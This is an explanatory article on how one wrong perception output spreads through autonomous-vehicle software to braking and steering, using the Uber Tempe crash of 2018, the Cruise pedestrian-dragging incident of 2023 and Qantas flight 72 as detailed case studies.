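# How one misclassification can spread from perception to control in autonomous systems

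## How does an autonomous system turn sensor readings into motion?

An autonomous vehicle is a car, drone or other robot that moves without a person at the controls. Its software runs the same cycle many times a second: it measures the surroundings, works out what is there, chooses a path and speed, and drives the motors and brakes to match. Most designs divide this work among separate programs, each of which takes the output of an earlier one as its input. Engineers call the whole arrangement the stack. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the leading stacks for cars as still predominantly modular in this way. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, set out much the same chain for self-driving cars, ground robots and drones. (A rival approach, end-to-end driving, trains the whole chain together.)

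Modular stacks appeal to developers, who can trace odd behaviour to one module and replace it without rebuilding the rest. The drawback is that each module works from a summary of the scene, in which a wrong entry looks the same as a correct one.

### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

A car travelling at 48 km/h (30 mph) takes three seconds to draw level with a person standing at the kerb 40 metres ahead.

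The system first senses its surroundings. Cameras record light, lidar (a laser scanner) times reflected pulses to build a 3D cloud of points, and radar measures distance and speed. The person appears in this data as a patch of pixels and a small cluster of points. If a parked van hides something from the sensors, the later stages receive no sensor data about it.

Detection draws a box around anything in the pixels and points that resembles an object. Classification gives the box a class label, such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist". Many detectors do both in one pass, but each can fail separately, so a correctly placed box can have the wrong label. Each box also has a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that may not equal the probability of being correct. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) notes that a detector typically outputs only a bounding box and a class label,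 leaving out the context of the scene. This output doesn't show, for example, whether a person is looking at a phone or running after a ball.

Tracking links the boxes from successive frames, where a frame is one round of sensor readings. Autoware's *Perception Component Reference Implementation Design*, which documents an open-source driving stack, defines tracking as associating detections across multiple frames. If the person's box shifts 14 centimetres in a tenth of a second, the person is walking at 1.4 metres a second. The stored positions make up the object's tracking history. The tracker passes on an object with an identity and a speed, but not the measurements used to produce each box. The steps so far are called perception, although Autoware's documents also include the next step.

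Prediction extends the track into the future. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) puts the horizon at several seconds in the classical pipeline. A predictor may apply different assumptions about movement to different classes, because a walking adult can step off the kerb and a bollard cannot. Autoware passes on each object's class, shape and predicted paths. If none of those paths includes a step into the road, the planner may not allow for one.

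The planner combines the predicted paths with the map and the route to choose one trajectory, meaning a path with a speed at each point along it. For example, the trajectory might slow the car and move it half a metre to the left. The planner passes on only this trajectory, without the rejected alternatives or the reasons for rejecting them. Control then converts it into commands for steering, throttle and brakes, in small and very frequent corrections (the lowest-level controllers on a drone can run 400 times a second, according to Zhang and colleagues). The controller receives only the path and speeds, with no information about the pedestrian, so it follows them in the same way even if the label was wrong.

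Some information bypasses the label. Autoware also sends its planner the obstacles it has picked out from the sensor data and an occupancy grid, a map of which patches of ground are occupied and which are free. A misclassified person still occupies a cell in that grid, so the planner can avoid it. But the cell shows only where the person is now and doesn't predict whether they are about to walk into the lane.

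### Where a score becomes a decision

A neural network computes with continuous values, such as a score for how closely an object resembles a pedestrian. The car has to choose between distinct actions, so the driving software converts continuous scores into discrete choices at several points.

The detection threshold is the first point at which the system discards evidence. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a paper from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran five detectors on images of stop signs and averaged their scores after setting any score under 0.20 to zero. Scores of 0.19 and 0.21 are nearly the same evidence, but the lower one is treated as if there were no sign. If all five models scored a sign at 0.19, the average would be zero. The researchers chose the threshold for their own scenario and do not offer it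 as a general safety benchmark; a slow warehouse robot could use a lower threshold than a fast car.

Next comes the choice of the top label. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the classifier gives the person 0.41 for "pedestrian", 0.39 for "cyclist" and 0.20 for everything else. In symbols, the stack picks

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \, p_k$$

the class $k$ with the largest score $p_k$, and writes "pedestrian". In the next frame the top two scores swap, and it writes "cyclist". The evidence has moved by 0.02 and the label has changed completely, perhaps taking the predicted speed and path with it. A stack could pass the full list of scores downstream instead. How far anyone should trust those scores is a question of calibration, the match between stated confidence and the observed frequency of being right.

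The system discards alternatives for the last time when it chooses a manoeuvre, and this time it must. If a car could pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, averaging the two plans would steer it straight into the obstacle.

For the stop sign, Vassilev and colleagues join the score to the physics of braking. With speed $s$ in km/h, reaction time $r$ in seconds and road friction $f$, the stopping distance in metres is

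$$sd = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250 f}$$

The first term is the distance the car covers before it starts to brake, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. At 30 mph with a one-second reaction, they calculate a stopping distance of 25.84 metres on dry asphalt ($f = 0.75$) and 50.72 metres on wet ($f = 0.25$). The vehicle can stop comfortably if the average score is at or above the chosen threshold while the sign is still at least that far away. By the same calculation, the car can stop in time for the pedestrian at 40 metres on a dry road but not on a wet one. Each further tenth of a second of processing adds 1.3 metres to the stopping distance, so designers cannot simply give the system more time.

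### False positives and false negatives

A detector can report something that is not there (a false positive) or miss something that is (a false negative). Vassilev and colleagues connect false positives with phantom braking, in which a car brakes for no real obstacle, and false negatives with a failure to react to an actual hazard.

A false negative may cause the car to drive into a person it failed to detect. A false positive may cause it to brake or swerve for an obstacle that isn't there. Unnecessary braking may be merely overcautious on an empty road, but it can cause a collision when another car is following closely. At 30 mph, a following driver who needs one second to react travels 13.4 metres before braking. If both cars then brake equally hard, they will collide if the gap between them was shorter than that. Swerving can be worse, because there may be a car in the next lane.

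Raising the detection threshold reduces false detections but increases missed ones. If designers raise it from 0.20 to 0.50, the car brakes for fewer shadows, but the system discards a detection of a pedestrian in fog that scores 0.35. This trade-off is worst where the car most needs early warning. In the NIST experiments, poor light from fog or a low sun reduced the detectors' performance more than the other conditions did, and performance also fell with distance. The detectors were general-purpose models and most of the scenes were simulated, so the effects may differ in size in a production vehicle, though their direction is probably the same.

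In a misclassification, unlike a phantom or missed detection, the detector finds the pedestrian and puts the box in the right place, but the classifier calls the person a stationary object. The forecast based on that label is then wrong. Changing labels preceded the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona. Such an error does no harm if it stays inside the software. Zhang and colleagues stress that a disturbance at the sensors matters only if it persists through the later modules and changes what the vehicle physically does.

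### Control authority

The possible effect of a surviving error depends on the control authority of the signal that carries it, meaning how much that signal can change braking, steering or thrust. A signal that can command at most 2 m/s² of braking can slow a car by 3.6 km/h in half a second, compared with 14.4 km/h for one that can command 8 m/s². If the signals are false for that half second, passengers may hardly notice the weaker braking, while the stronger braking is the start of an emergency stop.

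How much a label affects the car's motion also depends on what other information the system uses to choose an action. In many designs, the label "pedestrian" widens the range of paths the planner expects the person might take, and the planner weighs that against distance, speed and the free space on the other side. These other quantities limit the effect of a wrong label. Under a rule such as "if stop sign, then stop", the label alone selects the action, so a falsely detected stop sign will halt the car even on an open road with nothing in its lane. Emergency braking functions are often designed to work more like this rule, because waiting for more evidence at ten metres would delay braking too long.

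### Tight and loose coupling

The usual terms for how directly one part of a system affects the next, tight and loose coupling, come from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Tight coupling means "there is no slack or buffer or give between two items", according to a passage quoted in HiddenCove's *When Accidents Are Normal*. In Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, a tightly coupled process cannot wait, its steps come in a fixed order, and only one method reaches the goal. A loosely coupled system allows delays, reordered steps, and substitutes.

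An object's label affects braking most directly when the planner responds to each frame immediately and uses no other evidence. The effect is less direct when the planner also checks the occupancy grid, or begins with slight braking that it can reverse a moment later.

Perrow distinguished coupling from interactive complexity, the potential for parts to affect one another outside the planned sequence and in ways that nobody foresaw. A system can have one without the other. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when a part fails, the failure spreads, but everyone can understand what happened. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can delay or withdraw a mistaken decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought serious accidents in such a plant were inevitable in the long run, even if rare.

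A driving stack has feedback loops, though most diagrams show it as a simple line. Autoware can feed its tracked objects back into detection to fill gaps, so an error in a track may influence the next round of bounding boxes. The planner also depends on indirect information, which Perrow lists as a mark of complexity.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) accepts Perrow's two properties but rejects his pessimism. It argues that he considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, and that designers can also decouple systems. This criticism is not quite fair to the later Perrow, whose encyclopedia article recommends redesigning dangerous systems to be more loosely coupled. Both sides use the example of air traffic control, which became safer when rules kept aircraft well apart, because controllers then had time to correct mistakes.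 A car approaching a pedestrian has less time, only three seconds in the case above.

### Cascading and common-cause failures

Tight coupling lets one fault cause another, but two elements can also fail together without either causing the other. *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO, 2018) distinguishes cascading failures, in which one element's failure causes another to fail, from common-cause failures, in which a single event or root cause directly causes several elements to fail.

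Three Mile Island had both a cascade and a common-cause failure, as Ohio University's *Book Review* of Perrow recounts. In the cascade, perhaps a cup of water leaked from some seals and probably produced a false control signal. The signal stopped two cooling pumps, the turbines shut down, and heat began to build up in the reactor. The common-cause failure involved the two emergency pumps meant for such an event. Both started, but they ran against valves that maintenance work had left closed two days earlier, so neither helped.

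In the car, a wrong label that leads to a wrong predicted path and then late braking follows the pattern of a cascade, although ISO's word "failure" is a slight stretch because the classifier may be working exactly as designed. Low sun that blinds every camera at once is a common cause. An independent check between two stages can interrupt a cascade, but comparing two similar parts may be useless against a common cause. ISO gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors and reports a fault when they differ by 5 °C or more. If both drift by the same amount, the system reports nothing. Two pedestrian detectors that process the same glare-filled image can likewise produce matching errors.

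## How did changing labels contribute to the fatal Tempe crash of 2018?

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own sensors and software, was driving itself at about 44 mph (20 metres a second), with one employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. But the software never labelled her a pedestrian, and the car did not brake for her in time.

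In May 2018, *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn't Prevent the Deadly Arizona Pedestrian Crash* (Meyer, 2018) relayed a report that Uber blamed the software that decides whether to avoid an object. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), also found problems at earlier stages, in how the software labelled the pedestrian and predicted her path.

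### The last 5.6 seconds

Investigators built their timeline from the car's logs. In this condensed version, each label and predicted path applies until a later row replaces it.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; outside the car's path | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Static | Continued |
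| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | Continued |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane | Continued |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | Continued |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Planned to pass to the right of the object |
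| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Operator took the wheel, at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had already slowed by a few miles an hour, mostly because its route included a right turn at the next junction. Some accounts still use the figures in NTSB's *Preliminary Report* (2018), which stated that the system recognized the emergency 1.3 seconds before impact. The final report changed that to 1.2 seconds.

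### Labels and tracking history

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history and from a "goal" typical of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, the goal was to continue along that lane. When the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* from the same investigation.

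The software calculated speed from the change in position between frames, so a reset left it with one position and no speed. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road throughout, but when the label changed to "vehicle" 4.2 seconds before impact, the software predicted a static path. By 3.9 seconds, the label had held long enough for the software to predict movement again. A tenth of a second later, the label began switching and the history was lost again.

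The reset explains only part of the failure. The software kept the "bicycle" label from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, long enough to build up a new history, but still predicted a path along the left lane. It had assigned her the goal of a cyclist riding with the traffic, and about a second of sideways movement did not change its prediction. A history going back to 5.2 seconds before impact would have included several metres of sideways movement, which is hard to reconcile with someone riding along a lane. It is uncertain how the software would have weighed that evidence, since the NTSB notes that path prediction relied on many factors beyond the ones in its report.

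The correct label would not have been enough by itself either. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that such a person would cross the road only from their observed velocity, and only while it kept detecting them and labelling them as a pedestrian. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing mid-block, and their training covered such crossings.

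In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a mailing-list exchange between safety engineers shortly before the final report came out, Driscoll (2019) asked why a car needs more than two classes: things it must not hit, and things it can, such as windblown plastic bags. Peter Ladkin, to whom Driscoll was replying, pointed out that the software had no reliable trajectory for the object because it kept relabelling it. The software therefore couldn't simply infer that the object, whatever it was, was moving into the car's path. Two classes are probably too few for forecasts several seconds ahead, but when a collision is two seconds away, an object's position and velocity matter much more than its label.

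The published timeline contains labels but no confidence scores. The classifier may have scored "vehicle" and "other" almost equally as it switched between them, or it may have given the wrong label a high score each time. These problems would need different fixes, and the published record isn't enough to tell which one occurred. The record does show that the label determined whether the software kept an object's history and which goal it assigned to the object.

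### Unknown objects as static objects

The software labelled anything it could not identify as "other". It assigned these objects no goal, so it treated their current position as fixed and considered them possible obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path. This is reasonable for a traffic cone, but it meant that the software did not plan for a person walking towards the car's lane until she had nearly reached it.

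At 1.5 seconds before impact, the label changed from "bicycle" back to "other", when Herzberg was already partly in the car's lane. The software treated her as a stationary object and planned to steer to the right of her. But she was walking from left to right, so the planned path went through the space she was about to enter. The plan remained valid for only two more data points. At 1.2 seconds the label became "bicycle" again, her predicted path lay fully in front of the car, and steering around her was no longer possible.

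The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. According to the *Preliminary Report*, it was operating normally and produced no diagnostic messages. A fault monitor could not have helped, because the software was following its rules. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency, a hazard from a design that works as built but is inadequate for the situation.

### One second without braking

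Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would require a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration builds up) above 5 m/s³. When the software detected an emergency, it held back its planned braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the second began.

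If braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision, the car then braked as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It did not brake hard just to reduce the speed of the impact.

These rules conflict. A car that already needs more than the permitted braking will need even more after travelling another second towards the same obstacle. The car could brake to its limit after the wait only if the required braking had fallen, for example because a pedestrian had walked clear or the software had corrected its estimate.

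Uber told investigators that it added the delay to avoid extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. Ladkin criticised the labelling but thought there were sound technical reasons for such a delay, including the risk of rear-end collisions. Uber's records make this worry plausible. They list 37 other crashes and incidents involving its cars in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of the 25, if any, followed unnecessary braking.

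The crash complicates any general recommendation for looser coupling. Although the predicted path was tightly coupled to the label and changed as soon as the label did, braking was loosely coupled to emergency detection, and the resulting one-second delay made the outcome worse. Persistence filters, which wait for a detection to appear in several frames, also add delay to reduce false alarms. But Uber's delay came when the car had almost no time left, and it relied on an operator who had received no warning.

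### How early the car had to brake

The two limits fix how much warning the car needed in order to stop. At 20 m/s, with deceleration building at $j = 5$ m/s³ to a maximum of $a = 7$ m/s², the brakes take

$$t_r = \frac{a}{j} = \frac{7}{5} = 1.4 \text{ s}$$

to reach full permitted strength. In that time the car loses 4.9 m/s and covers

$$v t_r - \frac{1}{6} j t_r^3 = 28 - 2.3 \approx 25.7 \text{ m}$$

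Braking from the remaining 15.1 m/s to a stop takes another $15.1^2 / (2 \times 7) \approx 16.3$ metres. The total braking distance is 42 metres, which a car at 20 m/s covers in 2.1 seconds. Without the jerk limit, the distance would be $20^2 / (2 \times 7) \approx 29$ metres, which a car at that speed covers in 1.4 seconds.

To stop fully within the system's own limits, the car needed to begin braking 2.1 seconds before impact. At that point, the software labelled the pedestrian a "bicycle" and predicted a path along the next lane. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, which was slightly too late for a full stop even if full permitted braking had begun instantly. A full stop was therefore already impossible when the system suppressed braking for the next second.

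Braking 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg according to its recorded speeds, could still have made the crash less severe. By a rough calculation, immediate braking within the system's limits would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. The jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber later adopted would have cut it to a little over 20 mph, with about a third of the actual impact energy. By this estimate, the slow build-up of the brakes contributed at least as much to the severity of the crash as the one-second wait.

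The car also didn't need to stop completely to avoid hitting Herzberg. She was crossing the road, so any slowing would have given her more time to get clear. Volvo's simulations of its own emergency braking show how much that extra time can matter.

### The braking system that Uber had disabled

The XC90 came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled both whenever its own software was driving. Uber and Volvo gave two reasons for this. Their radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and the brake module could not choose between competing commands.

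Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded, with 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes came on at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 runs, because the braking gave her time to walk past, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, and the simulation assumed ideal sensors and a steady walk in a straight line. Volvo's stated upper speed for the pedestrian function was also 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed during most of the approach. However, when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, physically tested the same car model at the same speed with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

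Volvo's system did not depend on Uber's labels, so it could have braked regardless of how Uber's software classified the pedestrian. The NTSB concluded that Uber removed a layer of redundancy by disabling Volvo's system without replacing its full capabilities. Ladkin was more sympathetic, because running two safety systems together requires the huge task of analysing every way they might interact. Both views seem right, but Uber's replacement did less than Volvo's system, since it would not brake merely to soften an impact.

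### The operator and the company

The NTSB judged the probable cause to be the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It was streaming a television programme. She looked down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. Her last downward glance began about 6 seconds before the impact and ended about 1 second before it.

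The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. They seem to have subtracted the car's minimum stopping time, 2.1 seconds, from the time left before impact. This probably underestimates the driver's time by about a second, because a car braking to a stop covers only about half the distance it would cover at constant speed in the same time. At the 0.92 g that police measured for this car and road, stopping from 20 m/s takes about 22 metres, which the car would cover in 1.1 seconds at its original speed.

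The NTSB also named three contributing factors at Uber: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against automation complacency, the decline in attention when people watch a system that rarely fails. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department or dedicated safety manager. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the cameras pointed at operators. In autumn 2017, the division had removed the second employee from each car.

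This operator had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. Research on monitoring suggests that people become less likely to catch a failure after a long run of uneventful trips, yet Uber's design relied on an operator in that position to respond in an emergency. The report also lists factors outside the company, including Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's weak oversight of testing.

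Commentators disagree about how much blame belongs to the software. Visual Expert criticises the investigators for leaving the driving system out of the contributing factors, even though the system took more than four seconds to identify the hazard. 4brad's *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* mainly blames the operator and Uber's rules for operators and treats the software as secondary, arguing that every prototype makes dangerous mistakes. Visual Expert's criticism is fair to the wording of the probable cause but not to the whole report. The investigators also found that Uber failed to manage the risk from software that could not correctly classify Herzberg or predict her path, and that the braking rules increased the danger.

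When tracing how an error spreads, the number of independent chances to stop it matters more than how blame is ranked. An attentive operator could have prevented the crash despite the changing labels. Better path prediction could have prevented it even with an inattentive operator, and Volvo's braking system probably could have too.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a maximum speed of 25 mph. The revised software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber shortened the action suppression delay, then removed it. It also allowed hard braking to make an impact less severe and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on, after Uber moved its radars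 to a different frequency and the two companies set rules for which system took priority. Each car again carried two employees, and a camera system alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but its cars were driving at no more than 25 mph, where mistakes are easier to recover from. With the new jerk limit and the old 7 m/s² ceiling, a car at that speed stops in about 11 metres, compared with 42 metres for the car in Tempe under the old limits. The effect of the change on needless hard braking at 45 mph remained untested.

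At the investigators' request, Uber also tested a September 2018 version of the software on the Tempe crash. According to the NTSB technical report, Uber said the new version would have labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It would have predicted that she was crossing into the car's path and begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact, almost twice the 2.1 seconds needed for a full stop under the old limits.

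The rerun is encouraging but limited evidence. Uber ran it on its own software, for a single crash whose details it already knew, and the new version contained other changes besides those made in response to the crash. Because the new software labelled Herzberg correctly, the rerun also did not test whether the fix that preserves the tracking history would have saved her if the labels had kept changing.

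## Where else has one wrong reading set off a harmful manoeuvre?

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet (6 metres) with her trapped underneath. Unlike Uber's car in Tempe, it had labelled the pedestrian correctly for more than 30 seconds before the impact. It moved forward again because its software recorded the frontal collision as a side collision at the moment of impact.

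Most of the technical evidence comes from Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to find the root cause. Cruise (2024) included a redacted version of Exponent's analysis in a filing to California's utilities regulator, along with a law firm's report on the company's dealings with officials. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from the two documents. He had no separate data from the car, and he advises readers to assume that both documents present Cruise as favourably as possible.

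### How the car lost track of the pedestrian

The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, a pedestrian started to cross the far side of the junction against her own signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and into the Nissan's, where she stopped because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds. It then threw her into the path of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

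The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Cruise's software had tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan accurately until that first impact. Almost two seconds before it, the software's predicted paths for them had become consistent with a collision. But the planner checked only whether either path would conflict with the Cruise car's own, not what might happen if the other two collided.

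About two seconds before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, its software stopped tracking her. It then tracked her intermittently and last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before impact. Some Cruise staff later called it unrealistic to expect the car to track a person through such an event. Koopman replies that developers' views of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering, and that software should not "forget" a pedestrian whom another vehicle has just hit a few feet away.

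The software still detected an unknown object and a patch of occupied space in front of the car. Even without a label, this was enough to make the car brake and steer slightly to the right 0.25 seconds before impact. The car had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it hit her.

### Could the car have stopped in time?

Exponent calculates that the car could have avoided all contact only by commanding the brakes at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which is when the pedestrian landed in its lane, about 6.5 metres ahead. Koopman concludes that the car had enough time to stop if it had responded immediately. That is true only in theory, because even a tenth of a second of processing would have made contact unavoidable. Braking slightly late would still have made the impact less severe.

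The argument that the collision was avoidable is stronger if it starts from the Nissan's impact, 2.1 seconds before the last moment for braking. At that impact, the Cruise car was roughly 23 metres from where it later hit the pedestrian, and it needed about 6.5 metres to stop. Exponent nevertheless writes that the collision may not have been avoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact, which is hard to reconcile with its own figure for the stopping distance. When Cruise announced the findings, it dropped the "may" and wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her".

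Exponent is more convincing about human drivers. People typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so most would have braked too late. Koopman objects that the analysis sometimes judges the car as a highly capable robot and sometimes as an ordinary driver. His objection seems fair, because companies often promote self-driving cars by pointing to their sensors and fast reactions.

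Koopman also criticises the car for speeding up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane the first time. The software correctly predicted that she would be out of the way when the car arrived. But the extra speed left less time to deal with anything unexpected, and Koopman thinks it may have broken a California rule that requires drivers to slow down for people in crosswalks.

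### How a wrong position led to the wrong manoeuvre

After a collision, Cruise's software chose whether to stay put or pull over out of traffic based on what the car had hit, which side had taken the impact, and how severe the collision seemed.

For the first of these, the software used only two groups. One contained motor vehicles and other large objects, and the other contained vulnerable road users, meaning people outside vehicles. The software put anything it could not identify in the second group and treated it as it would a pedestrian. This cautious default worked as intended, and Exponent concludes that the intermittent labels did not affect what the car did after the impact.

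The pedestrian's recorded position contributed to the manoeuvre. To work out which side of the car had been hit, the software used its tracking information from just before the impact. By then, the lidar sensors that supplied this information could detect only one of her legs, raised and bent out towards the next lane. The track did not match her real position, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. If it had recorded a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop. The side impact instead led to a less severe response, an outermost lane stop, in which the car pulls over to the edge of the road.

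The software misclassified the collision rather than an object, but the error affected the car's movement in much the same way as a wrong object label can. The software could classify the impact as front, rear, left or right, and its choice determined the manoeuvre.

The car's left front wheel ran over the pedestrian, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after first hitting her. It started moving again 0.05 seconds later, dragged her at up to 7.7 mph, and finally stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact.

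The pullover also depended on a second error. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should have been able to complete the manoeuvre by staying there. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the car's location as a suitable stopping place. Exponent lists the map error as a contributing factor. Koopman answers that map errors are inevitable and that a safe system has to cope with them.

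### Evidence the software did not use

Other data from the car indicated that a person was underneath it. The anti-lock brakes activated when the wheel ran over her. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the collision until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Traction control activated 3.8 seconds after the impact because her body was resisting the car's movement. As far as the redacted analysis shows, none of this changed the side-impact classification.

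The wheel data did eventually stop the car. The left rear wheel's rotation had drifted out of step with the other wheels, and at 5.8 seconds the software that monitors the car's own condition treated this as a malfunction and ordered a stop. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. As in Tempe, nothing on the car was broken, so the monitor misidentified the cause, but stopping was still the right response.

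The car took three seconds to stop from at most 7.7 mph, an average deceleration of no more than about 1.1 m/s². Exponent calls this an immediate stop, but the rate fits Koopman's reading of Cruise's documents, in which this mode slows the car gradually.

Cruise's remote assistance staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. One of them later described seeing and hearing the bumps. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for their guidance. He suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to design the car to move off so quickly.

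Unlike Uber's car during its one-second wait in Tempe, the Cruise car had already stopped. Waiting a few seconds would have blocked a lane and carried some risk of a rear-end collision, but it would have given the staff time to look at the video. Those drawbacks seem acceptable when a car has just hit something its software treats as a person.

### What the recall changed

Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless vehicles in November 2023 (recall number 23E-086). Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the defect as an unwanted pullover after a collision, which could happen when a pedestrian is low on the ground in the car's path. The company estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

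As a remedy, Cruise updated the part of its software that detects collisions and chooses the response. Cruise says that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was on 2 October. It does not explain in the filing how the new logic works. Like Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash, Cruise's claim concerns a single event whose details the company already knew.

The filing also says that the car "braked aggressively but still made contact". This is misleading about the timing, since the car had slowed by only 0.5 mph before it hit the pedestrian. Koopman finds that braking above 0.5 g began only after the impact.

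The remedy covers what the car does after a collision and doesn't address whether the software should have reacted sooner. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had opened an investigation in October 2023 into whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. According to the investigation's closing summary, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency analysed 2,759 reports, of which Cruise identified 1,113 as involving a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of those conflicts ended in a collision, and three caused injuries.

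In all five collisions, the car took avoiding action but still hit the pedestrian. The summary does not include how early the software recognised each person, so it is unclear from these cases whether late recognition was a recurring problem. NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2025 because the recall addressed the cars' behaviour after a collision and Cruise had stopped operating.

### Qantas flight 72

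A single wrong value can have a similar effect in a system that does not recognise objects. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, was cruising at 37,000 feet when its flight computers suddenly pushed the nose down. They were responding to a false value for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the computers automatically lower the nose to reduce the angle.

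This was a false measurement, not a misclassification. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), traces the error to one of the aircraft's three air data inertial reference units, which send the flight computers values such as airspeed and angle of attack. About two minutes before the aircraft pitched down, unit 1 began sending brief false values, or spikes, among its correct ones. It sent the false angles of attack as valid data. The other two units worked normally throughout the flight.

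The processor in unit 1 probably combined the value of one parameter with another parameter's label (the tag on a data message), so it sent out an unrelated number as an angle of attack. Investigators could not establish what triggered the fault. They considered whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip, but did not have enough evidence to confirm it or rule it out.

### How two spikes passed the checks

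With three units, two good values should be enough to reject a bad one. For most parameters, the flight computers did this by using the median of the three values. They treated angle of attack differently because of where the sensors were. Sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. If the aircraft slipped sideways through the air, both sensors on the right could be wrong in the same way, which would make the median wrong too.

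Airbus therefore used the average of values 1 and 2. The ATSB describes the checks around that average, which worked roughly like this:

1. The computer compared all three values 25 times a second. If one stayed too far from the median for more than a second, the computer rejected air data from that unit for the rest of the flight.
2. If value 1 or 2 strayed too far from the median even briefly, the computer stopped using the current values and held the last good result for 1.2 seconds.
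3. When the 1.2 seconds were over, the computer took the current average of values 1 and 2 for one sample. It did not check this sample against the median or limit how far the result could jump.
4. After that, it returned to its normal calculation, in which the result could change only at a limited rate.

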